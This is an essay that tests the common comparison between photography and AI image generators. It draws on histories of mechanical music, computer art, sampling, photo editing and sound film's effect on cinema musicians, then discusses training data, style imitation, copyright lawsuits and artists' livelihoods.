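People who cite photography already know that it ended well. In *When Machines Change Art*, Hertzmann, a computer scientist at Adobe, looks at a wider range of inventions and finds a regular pattern. Artists first use the new machine to imitate older art, critics warn that it will kill art, some occupations shrink, and new kinds of artistic work appear. Hertzmann can't think of any new medium that killed art, but he admits that he mostly chose inventions that succeeded. Some of his history also needs checking,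 such as the doubtful story he repeats about Delaroche.

### Sousa and the machines that played music

By 1906 Americans could buy phonographs and player pianos, which played tunes from holes punched in a paper roll. The bandmaster John Philip Sousa attacked both in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906). He worried mainly about people who made music at home. He argued that children who could hear music without practising would stop practising, so amateurs would disappear and their teachers would lose their living. He also thought music should express a soul, which a machine lacked. Eastlake had made a similar argument about photography and free will.

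His evidence was thin. He said families were buying fewer of the cheaper instruments. He also cited a London journalist who had noticed that music was declining in British homes, but the journalist partly blamed young women's new love of sport.

Sousa also had money at stake, as he openly said, because companies could put his marches on rolls and records without paying him. Warfield (2009) shows in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* that Sousa's article was part of a campaign to change copyright law, and that his own band made many recordings. As a young man, Sousa had conducted his own orchestration of *H.M.S. Pinafore* when American companies could legally perform it without paying Gilbert and Sullivan. Still, Warfield thinks Sousa's concern for amateurs may have been sincere.

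Paul Cromelin of the Columbia Phonograph Company replied that recordings would let gifted people in remote places learn from the greatest singers, and that nobody need miss the mediocre pianists. He was right that people would learn from records. The jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself partly by playing along with them. Amateurs didn't disappear, though singing around the piano became much less common. Records also led to music that nobody could have made for a concert hall, such as albums built in the studio from many separate takes.

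The public accepted recorded music almost immediately, and Congress dealt with Sousa's financial complaint within three years. A 1909 law required manufacturers to pay composers two cents for each roll or record, but it did nothing for performers whom recordings might replace.

### A computer imitates Mondrian

Computers in the 1960s filled rooms in laboratories and universities, and hardly any artist could have lost work to one. Critics were hostile to computer art anyway, so fear for jobs can't be the only reason people reject machine-made art.

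In 1964 A. Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, programmed a computer to imitate Piet Mondrian's *Composition With Lines* (1917), in which short black bars form a rough circle. The program put each bar at a random point inside a circle, made it vertical or horizontal with equal probability, and chose its length and width at random within limits. It shortened bars near the top, as Mondrian had. Noll adjusted the rules by trial and error until the result looked enough like Mondrian's. Schubbach points out in *AI and Art* that asking "human or machine?" hides the human work behind the program.

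For *Human or Machine*, Noll (1966) showed photocopies of the two pictures to 100 people, 98 of them Bell Labs employees. Fifty-nine preferred the computer picture, and only 28 correctly said which one the computer had made.

Twenty-eight is far below chance, so most participants evidently shared a mistaken idea of what a computer would do. They expected its picture to be orderly, but Mondrian's arrangement of bars was more orderly than the one Noll generated with random numbers. Only 13 per cent of non-technical staff answered correctly, compared with 35 per cent of technical staff. Noll reports this difference as overwhelming, with a chi-square statistic of 149.8, but that can't be right because the statistic cannot exceed the number of people in a comparison like this. Recalculating it from his percentages gives about 4, which is only just significant.

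The preference for the computer picture is also less certain than it sounds:

$$P(X \ge 59) \approx 0.044, \qquad P(X \ge 59 \text{ or } X \le 41) \approx 0.089$$

Here $X$ is the number of people out of 100 who would choose the computer picture if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Noll's result is significant only if he was testing for a preference in one direction, because chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in favour of either picture, about 9 per cent of the time. The preference was clearer among the 34 people who liked abstract art, about three-quarters of whom chose the computer picture.

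Participants didn't mark down the picture they believed a computer had made, unlike many people in recent experiments with AI labels. Noll cautioned that his colleagues were used to new technology and had little artistic training, so artists might have reacted differently. He had also tested only one pair of pictures, and the photocopies removed any effect of Mondrian's paint or canvas size.

### Computer art and its critics

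In February 1965 Georg Nees showed computer drawings in Stuttgart, in one of the first exhibitions of computer art. According to the computer artist Frieder Nake, artists at the opening became so hostile that the philosopher Max Bense tried to calm them by calling the work "artificial art". That April the Howard Wise Gallery in New York showed Noll's pictures, and the Digital Art Museum's *A. Michael Noll* calls this the earliest exhibition of its kind in the United States. The *New York Herald Tribune* found the work cold and soulless.

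Computer specialists were more welcoming. History of Information's *Michael Noll's "Human or Machine"* notes that Noll's imitation of Mondrian won a computing magazine's art contest that August. But the art critic Jed Perl was still dismissing it almost sixty years later. HOLO's *Computer Art Pioneer A. Michael Noll Strikes Back at Critic* (2023) quotes Noll's reply that it was not "copycat stuff", because he had credited Mondrian and was investigating what digital art could do.

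Harold Cohen had an easier route into museums because he was already a successful painter, and had represented Britain at the Venice Biennale in 1966. In the early 1970s he began writing AARON, a program that made drawings. According to Ferenczi, it first produced abstract line drawings that Cohen coloured by hand, and later more complex pictures in colour, using drawing and painting machines he had built. As Ferenczi says, the program decided the composition of individual drawings, but it followed rules Cohen had written. Unlike the companies behind today's image generators, he did not train AARON on other artists' pictures.

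Cohen spent decades developing AARON instead of making each picture directly. The Tate Gallery in London exhibited the work in 1983, and the Whitney Museum in New York devoted an exhibition to AARON in 2024, eight years after Cohen's death. Some computer art reached a major museum within twenty years of the Stuttgart exhibition, but Perl's criticism suggests that computer art is still not fully accepted.

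### Sampling

Musicians' organisations also fought electronic instruments. Hertzmann writes that the British Musicians' Union banned synthesisers and drum machines in 1982, but the "ban" was a motion by the union's Central London branch that never became national policy. Players feared that a producer with a keyboard would replace a string section. Some probably did lose studio work, though reliable figures are hard to find. Better evidence exists about sampling, in which a musician builds a new track from pieces of existing recordings.

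Sampling grew out of parties in the Bronx in the 1970s, where disc jockeys used two turntables to repeat the drum passages on funk records. Cheap digital samplers made the technique much easier in the 1980s. Critics called the results theft. They also said that hip-hop wasn't music, a complaint that Hertzmann attributes mostly to racism.

Sampling could help create a new style of music without benefiting the musician who was sampled. In 1969 Gregory Coleman, the drummer of the American soul group the Winstons, played a solo of about seven seconds in "Amen, Brother". Producers have since used it in thousands of tracks. In Britain in the 1990s, they sped it up and cut it into pieces to make jungle, a style of dance music that could hardly have existed without it. Coleman hadn't lost a job to a machine, but he received no royalties and died poor in 2006.

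Copyright law later changed how the music sounded. In 1991 an American judge ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using a recording without permission. Record companies then insisted on licences for samples, and albums made from dozens of samples became very expensive to release.

The music industry accepted rap fairly quickly, but older institutions took longer. The Grammy awards added a rap category in 1989, about 16 years after the first Bronx parties, and the rapper Kendrick Lamar won the Pulitzer Prize for music in 2018.

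### Digital photo editing

Digital photo editing mainly threatened people's trust in photographs. *National Geographic* caused a scandal in 1982 by moving two Egyptian pyramids closer together in a photograph to fit its cover, and after Photoshop went on sale in 1990, anyone with a suitable computer could make similar changes. Retouchers who worked with brushes and chemicals had to learn the software or lose work, though it is unclear how many did either.

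Advertisers adopted digital editing within a few years, and artists used it to make large, seamless pictures of scenes that no camera had recorded. Andreas Gursky removed buildings from his view of the Rhine, *Rhein II* (1999), which sold for $4.3 million in 2011. A newspaper photographer could still be fired for the same kind of edit. People have accepted digital editing, but whether they accept a particular edit depends on what the picture is for.

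### The musicians in the cinema pit

The jobs that sound film destroyed were fairly new. According to the union journal *International Musician* (1931), cinema owners first tried showing films without music, but audiences missed it, so cinemas became a major employer of musicians. Allegro's *Music History* (2010) reports that about 22,000 musicians were playing in American cinemas by 1926.

The first feature film with a synchronised musical score appeared that August. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 1,300 cinemas equipped for sound at the start of 1929 and 13,128 two years later, out of about 22,000. Sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, according to Allegro, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost almost $50,000 a year. An owner who dismissed such an orchestra could recover the cost of the equipment in less than four months.

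The American Federation of Musicians collected 2 per cent of its working members' income, so its accounts show how many still had theatre jobs:

| Financial year | Theatre musicians paying the levy |
|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 19,780 |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 |

The number of employed theatre musicians fell by 9,985 in two years. The Bureau gives 9,885, a subtraction error repeated in *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film. Hertzmann's figure of 20,000 lost jobs is closer to the number of theatre musicians employed at the start of the period.

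The Depression began in the middle of this period and probably contributed to the job losses. To separate its effect from that of sound film, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., for a second report that November, because it thought the Depression had affected the city less than others of its size. Washington's cinemas, which were racially segregated, had employed 193 permanent musicians. After all the cinemas switched to sound, 72 were left.

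The Bureau then tried to find out what had happened to 101 musicians who had lost their jobs in the white cinemas:

| About a year later | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

A few musicians were better off. One had been studying law and preferred his prospects as a lawyer, and another's advertising business grew once he had more time for it. But an organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher in the same kind of theatre for $10, plus $15 for advertising work. A man who had played with the singer Chaliapin at the opera in Petrograd put $5,000 into a music shop and was living off the capital. The Bureau's investigator visited about 50 homes and found only two or three cases of dire need, but most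 of the musicians were unhappy with their new lives and hoped to return to music.

New technology also created jobs, but mostly for people other than the musicians it had displaced. Radio was the main new employer of musicians, but one Washington station paid 81 of them an average of only $63 for four weeks' work, less than most cinema players had earned in a single week. Cinema chains claimed to have hired more extra projectionists than the roughly 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs. That seems doubtful, because the projectionists' union, which also included stagehands and studio mechanics, had grown by only about 7,700 members. In Washington's white cinemas, the number of projectionists and assistants rose only from 103 to 107, though the assistants became full projectionists and their pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

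Songwriters prospered from sound film too. *The Birth of the Talkies* reports that George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract to write for their first sound film. Koenig's study of television and entertainers explains that when one performance can reach a national audience instead of a few hundred people in a hall, the most popular performers can gain customers while lesser ones lose them. Hanssen's *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (2020) finds that the switch to sound ended many more acting careers than usual, among minor actors as well as stars.

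### The campaign against canned music

Film critics complained that sound was destroying the art of film, and the musicians' union made a similar case to the public. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*, the union founded the Music Defense League in 1930 and spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements. These showed a robot grinding up instruments in a mincer, trying to soothe a baby and courting an unwilling muse. In one advertisement, the union objected that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres. The union's president, Joseph Weber, expected people to tire of mechanical music and want the real thing.

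Audiences evidently didn't miss live orchestras enough to stay home when recorded sound replaced them. Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro. Moviegoers also benefited, because every cinema could now play a score written for the particular film and performed by skilled musicians.

Strikes achieved little more. In 1927, musicians in St. Louis won seven weeks' full pay without having to play, but strikes in other cities failed to stop the dismissals. The New York branch picketed cinemas in 1936 and called for a boycott, then gave up in July 1937.

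Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, says that the union exercised "complete control" over professional musicians in the United States. But cinema owners no longer needed live players, so withdrawing them put little pressure on the owners. Record companies did need players, and in 1942 the union stopped its members from making records. Within little more than two years, the major companies had agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians for free public concerts. Washington's cinemas had dismissed their players more than ten years before that agreement.

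## How far does the comparison with photography hold?

The comparison with photography works well against one objection to AI pictures, that nobody can make art by pressing a button. It works much less well against complaints about training data, imitation and lost income. People who cite photography seldom spell out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Photography met the same objections that image generators meet now.
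2. Those objections proved wrong.
3. Image generators resemble photography in the respects that matter.
4. So the present objections will prove wrong too.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and each is only partly true.

### Hertzmann's case

Adobe researcher Aaron Hertzmann made the most careful version of the argument in *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), four years before image generators reached the public. He argued that many people dismissed photography as mechanical and that it took over some older trades, but that it also gave artists a new medium and pushed painters towards more inventive work. He predicted "the same trajectory" wherever AI tools cause controversy.

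Hertzmann's forecast also depends on his view that art is a social act between people, like giving a present. On this view, a computer can't be an artist, however good its pictures are. It is a tool, and the artist is the person using it. In the interview *Aaron Hertzmann on Caring about People* (Bauman, 2026), he describes three stages in the life of a new medium: people play with it, then imitate older media with it, then find out what it does best. Filmmakers took decades to reach the third stage. If he is right, these stages would explain why so much AI art looks like work in older media.

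Hertzmann (2023), in *A Catalog of "AI" Art Analogies*, suggests that a criticism of AI art may be naive if people could make the same criticism of photography. This is a much stronger use of the comparison than predicting how AI art will be received from how photography was. Someone who says a picture isn't art because a machine did the drawing has also ruled out Nadar's portraits, and must either accept that or find a better reason. The argument would work even if everyone had loved photography in 1839, because it depends only on what people think of photographs today.

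The filter removes only criticisms that also apply to photographs. In the same catalogue, Hertzmann concedes that the comparison understates short-term harm to artists and leaves out where the training data came from.

### Were the old objections the same, and were they wrong?

Philosophical objections have changed least. Gal (2025), in *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?*, points out that philosophers of art were already arguing about forgery, mass production and how much control a user has. Eastlake's claim that a machine lacks free will could be made about AI today almost unchanged. But critics of AI also object that it was built from artists' work without permission, and critics in the 1850s had no reason to say this about Daguerre's process.

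Most writers welcomed photography in 1839, and the famous attacks came about twenty years later. The link between photography and abstract painting is weak. Yet *Advances in Art* (2026) calls the response to such technologies "remarkably consistent", and *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) repeats the familiar story that critics attacked photography when it was invented and painters then turned to abstraction. *The Cultivated Practices* takes this story from Hertzmann, so its agreement with him is not independent evidence.

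The second premise, that the objections proved wrong, groups together several different outcomes. Eastlake was right that the plates of 1857 distorted colours, and chemists later solved the problem. People who denied that photographs could be art lost the argument, partly because ideas about art changed. People who feared for the engravers were right, though what they feared took several decades to happen.

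Hertzmann quotes the painter and photographer Henri Le Secq, who had said by 1863 that photography had killed portraiture, "once the livelihood of the artist". There is little evidence of harm on that scale, but Hertzmann makes a different point, that nobody seems to regret the loss of the older kinds of portrait. A loss can be real even if nobody regrets it 160 years later, when the portraitists who might have regretted it are dead and everyone alive grew up with cameras.

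### Learning only from the winners

Histories of art machines mostly cover the successful ones. Suppose critics dismissed 100 new machines, of which 20 became established and 80 disappeared. A historian who starts from what is in museums today will find only the 20 machines that the critics were wrong about, although the success rate across all 100 was 20 per cent.

Bayes' rule shows how much the complaints themselves reveal:

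$$P(\text{lasts} \mid \text{complaints}) = \frac{P(\text{complaints} \mid \text{lasts})}{P(\text{complaints})} \times P(\text{lasts})$$

If critics complain about nearly every new machine, their complaints don't change the chance that a particular machine will last. Hostile reviews are therefore not evidence for or against image generators being the next photography.

Hertzmann raises the problem of selection himself and answers that artistically limited inventions fade away, like Smell-o-Vision, which released scents in cinemas. His other example, the pitch-correction software Auto-Tune, is a poor one, since music producers still use it widely. He also asks whether anyone can name a new medium that people unambiguously regret inventing "as an artistic tool". That question doesn't cover the harm a machine can do to the people working in an art while benefiting the art itself. Sound film easily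 passes his test, though it put thousands of theatre musicians out of work.

Image generators are unlikely to disappear as Smell-o-Vision did, because so many people already use them. Who will gain and who will lose is still uncertain, and a list of inventions that lasted is little help in predicting that.

Comparing AI art with industrialization instead of photography leads to a different forecast. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) compares today's artists with the artisans whom factories displaced, and concludes that artists are being displaced too. Choosing this precedent is as selective as choosing photography. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, warns against settling on any single comparison. A generator can resemble a search engine, a library and an author, and someone who accepts one likeness too early will overlook the others.

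### Trained on the competition

The most serious objection concerns the third premise. Photography "did not extract from painters to build itself", according to Milwaukee Independent. Daguerre needed silver, iodine, mercury and a lens, and his process would have worked even if nobody had ever painted a picture. Developers can't teach a generator to imitate watercolour without pictures that look like watercolours. Rosson's *What Is AI Doing To Art?* describes how Stability AI paid the German non-profit LAION to compile a database of billions of images. Many artists discovered only later that their work was in it.

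Photographers copied pictures too, as defenders point out, and Bingham's cheap photograph of an engraving undercut the engraving itself. But people could build and use a camera without copying any pictures, whereas developers need other people's pictures to build a generator.

It was also easier to see whose picture a photographer had copied. Leitch and Chen (2025) argue in *Unlimited Editions* that original and copy remained distinct in nineteenth-century reproductions. Pears, for example, advertised soap with *Bubbles*, a single identifiable painting by John Everett Millais. A generated advertisement may draw on the work of thousands of artists, and even a company that wanted to pay them would struggle to work out each artist's share.

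Another reply is that human artists learn from other people's pictures without paying for them. Hertzmann agrees that all art draws on earlier art, but he rejects the idea that a program learns "just like" a person, and notes that people may copy only within limits. Scale also matters. A student who spends five years absorbing an illustrator's style becomes one more competitor and can take on perhaps a few commissions a week, whereas a trained generator can serve all the illustrator's clients in the same afternoon. Society might reasonably tolerate such students and still want rules for generators.

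Leitch and Chen argue that an artist's works are valuable because death limits their number, and that a generator's infinite supply of imitations is therefore worthless. That may be true for a collector who wants a Renoir, but not for a restaurant that wants a cheerful lunch scene for its menu. Customers on the stock-image marketplace bought large numbers of images labelled as AI-generated.

Hertzmann also dislikes the word "theft", because copying a picture file doesn't remove the original. That is a fair point about the word, but artists who still have their originals can object to a company using their work without paying for it.

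The Prindle Institute (2025) imagines a model trained only on works in the public domain, or only on the user's own art. Nobody could object that their work was used without consent, but if the model were good enough, living illustrators could still lose commissions to it. Consent and lost work are therefore separate complaints, and resolving one may not resolve the other.

Payment for training might not replace much lost income either. If a company paid 100 million dollars a year for a training set of 2 billion pictures, each picture would earn five cents. An illustrator with 500 pictures in the set would receive 25 dollars a year. A right to refuse the use of her pictures for training might be worth more to her, particularly if clients ask for her style by name.

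### Imitating a living artist

Some people accept the comparison with photography but consider imitating artists a separate wrong. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) argues that AI, as a new medium, is "fundamentally no different" from photography or digital art, but calls models made to mimic living artists a form of identity theft.

Artists have always had imitators, and Pictorialist photographers imitated the hazy look of contemporary painting. But a gum print that resembled a Whistler would not satisfy a buyer who wanted a painting by Whistler. An imitator using an image generator can type an artist's name, or train the program on her portfolio, and get an image close enough to her work for a client on a deadline, and her reputation helps to sell it.

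In 2022 Hertzmann expected people to lose interest in pictures "in the style of Van Gogh" fairly soon. The Ghibli-style craze came more than two years later, so interest in borrowed styles has lasted longer than he suggested, even if each fashion passes quickly.

Copyright gives artists limited help because it generally protects particular pictures and characters, not a drawing style. Axel Scheffler, who drew the monster in the children's book *The Gruffalo*, is "seriously considering" suing AI companies, according to TechRadar's *The Gruffalo's illustrator is threatening legal action against AI companies*. heise online's *KI-Kopien des Grüffelo* (2026) reports that German publishers had already sued OpenAI. Scheffler would probably have a better case over copies of the Gruffalo than over new animals drawn in his style.

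### Where the lawsuits stand

The courts have been slow. In January 2023 a group of artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in California, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), copyright claims continue against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, which covers trademarks and false endorsement. The next hearing is on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. The judge will hear arguments on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. The case still has no trial date.

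Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are also suing Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026 that requires Midjourney to hand over a copy of every picture and video used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. Someone at the company must swear that nothing is missing. The studios' lawyers should therefore be able to find out exactly what a leading generator was trained on, though the public may never see the data.

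Midjourney wants the judge to dismiss the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement, known as contributory infringement. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios respond that companies can still be liable if they intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney has also demanded that the studios disclose their own use of AI. The studios may not be reliable allies for illustrators, since a studio that owns decades of its employees' drawings could win this case and then train a generator on them.

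Other claims are at an earlier stage or have been dismissed. A company that photographs cars has accused Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed an artist's suit over the removal of copyright information from training pictures, but allowed the artist to try again.

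In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images lost its copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court in 2025. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the AI's training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported Getty's appeal in 2026.

No court in these cases has yet ruled on whether a company needs permission to train an image generator on copyrighted pictures. Such a ruling could affect what artists make as well as who gets paid, as the 1991 sampling case did in music.

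### Every genre, within a few years

The camera of 1839 could not record colour, a galloping horse or anything imaginary, so a miniaturist who lost customers to it could paint other subjects or hand-colour photographs. An image generator can produce portraits, dragons, botanical plates, logos and imitation photographs. An illustrator who changes genre is therefore likely to compete with it again, and photographers now compete with it too.

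Defenders of the comparison can reply that image generators, like cameras, have limits, and that artists can move to work the programs do badly. Comics were an example in 2022 but no longer by early 2026, and work that stays out of the programs' reach for less than four years is little use to someone planning a career.

AI image generation has spread far faster than photography did. Users of OpenAI's generator make as many pictures in about four and a half hours as photographers in Great Britain had made by 1862, on the estimate that Scharf cites. An engraver who finished his training at 20 in 1839 was past 60 when halftone printing began to take the rest of his trade, whereas an illustrator who left art school in 2022 faced competition from image generators in her first year at work.

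Photography also needed skilled operators for its first fifty years, a fact usually left out of the comparison. Some former miniaturists found work as operators. Image generators were almost as easy to use as a Kodak when they reached the public, so clients can often do without an operator. This may help explain why so few established illustrators on Pixiv switched to AI. In Britain, 22 per cent of visual arts businesses have adopted generative AI, compared with 51 per cent across the creative sector, according to a government-commissioned report cited by Art Basel.

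Hertzmann told Bauman that people often can't tell whether someone made a picture with AI, which is new, because "you could always tell the difference between painting and photography". "Always" is a slight exaggeration, since some coloured photographs looked much like painted miniatures. But few painters probably lost a sale because a buyer mistook their canvas for a photograph. Hertzmann says people now reject even handmade work if it looks AI-generated.

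### A scene before a lens

Photographers object to the comparison because a camera records something that was there. PetaPixel's *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta’s Algorithmic Photography* (2026) rejects the artist Joan Fontcuberta's attempt to count realistic AI images as a kind of photography. It argues that, by that logic, a realistic painting would be "Acrylic Photography".

Fstoppers' *AI Images That Look Real* goes further and says the historical analogy "collapses", because AI reprocesses existing pictures and has no connection to any event. It supports this partly by claiming, wrongly, that AI can't produce the same image twice. Many generators can if the user fixes the starting noise, but the main argument doesn't depend on this claim.

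*Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2025) identifies one way in which generated images are like photographs. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that we literally see objects through photographs, because what a photograph shows doesn't depend on what the photographer believes. Similarly, if a user asks for a picture of a named person, the result can resemble that person whatever the user believes that person looks like.

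But the resemblance comes from earlier pictures of the person, so it isn't evidence of what happened at a particular moment. If someone asks for the Eiffel Tower in last night's storm, the program may draw the tower accurately but invent the clouds. A photograph taken from a nearby window could be evidence of the storm.

The lack of a scene before a lens doesn't prevent AI pictures from being art, since paintings don't need one either. It matters more for predicting how generators will affect illustrators. Photography could record things more exactly than painters could, and both Eastlake, who denied that it was art, and Strand, who insisted that it was, based their arguments on that exactness. Generators have no comparable role of their own. They mostly make the kinds of invented pictures that illustrators already make, so they compete with illustrators more directly than the camera ever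 did.

### What has happened so far

If image generators were following photography's path, we would expect losses at the cheap end of the market, an influx of amateurs, new forms of art and eventually a renewed taste for handmade work.

Stock photographers have lost sales and highly rated freelancers have lost work, so the losses extend beyond the cheap end of the market. Artists at the very top may be safer. According to Art Basel's article, buyers are likely to prize scarcity and reputation even more, but there is a risk that the money will go to technology companies and a handful of famous artists. If that happens, a successful but little-known illustrator will have more to worry about than Sargent did.

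The amateurs have certainly arrived, as the newcomers who posted most of Pixiv's AI pictures show.

New forms are harder to assess. Some artists train models on their own archives, and adopters as a group have depicted new subjects, but the average picture became less distinctive. Hertzmann can answer that imitation always comes first. He may be right, but that makes his prediction hard to test. The Lumière brothers showed films in 1895, and *Citizen Kane* came out in 1941. A similar gap would mean waiting until the 2060s to judge whether AI art had produced anything new.

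The taste for handmade work is appearing sooner than the comparison would suggest. Miniatures came back about fifty years after the daguerreotype, whereas some clients already ask illustrators to prove that they did not use AI. Some of those clients may be worried about copyright, though, rather than interested in handmade work. The miniature revival is also not entirely encouraging, because many of its customers wanted painted copies of photographs.

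### An art can prosper while its workers don't

Hertzmann distinguishes the effects on workers now from the effects on an art over decades. In the long run, he says, a traditional role shrinks while the range of roles grows. He imagines asking in 1840 whether photography would hurt jobs for artists. The answer is yes if "artists" means painters and the other artists of that time, and no if it includes everyone we call an artist today.

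This is true, but the second answer doesn't help a portrait painter, because the income from film directing goes to other people in the future. Suppose 600 of 1,000 illustrators lose their work, and twenty years later 2,000 people earn a living from a new kind of picture. The number of working artists has more than doubled, but if only 50 of the original 600 are among those 2,000, the other 550 have still lost their profession.

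Hertzmann calls the protection of today's artists a labour issue, not an art issue, and thinks people disguise economic worries as judgements about art. If so, photography's success as an art can't resolve those worries, because it isn't evidence about artists' livelihoods.

Rosson argues that unemployment depends more on labour protection than on technology. She cites the legal scholar Ewan McGaughey's figure that 42 per cent of English workers were redundant after the Second World War, yet Britain maintained full employment. This shows that mass displacement need not lead to mass unemployment. But Britain badly needed workers for reconstruction and its government had planned for demobilisation, whereas nobody has made a comparable plan for illustrators.

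Rosson also observes that people don't remember photography for causing widespread job losses. That may be because few painters lost their livelihoods, or because nobody counted those who did.

### What photography can still teach

Photography's history gives good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know in advance what a new medium can't do, as Eastlake's technical complaints show, and equally good reason to distrust confident optimists. Menick thinks the best parallel between photography and AI is that their effects on art are often unpredictable, and the unexpected return of the miniature supports this view.

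The history of photography also shows that people decide the terms on which a technology spreads. France gave Daguerre's process to the public, while Talbot patented his, and photographers won copyright by going to court. People can accept image generators as tools for making art without accepting the terms on which companies trained them.

For a particular trade, the most useful lesson comes from the engravers, whose work lasted until printers could reproduce photographs well in ink. An illustrator can ask what still stops a client from using an image generator, and how hard that obstacle would be to remove. Awkward hands and inconsistent characters were poor protection, because engineers could fix them. A wedding photographer is better protected, because the couple want pictures of what actually happened, and somebody has to be there to take them.
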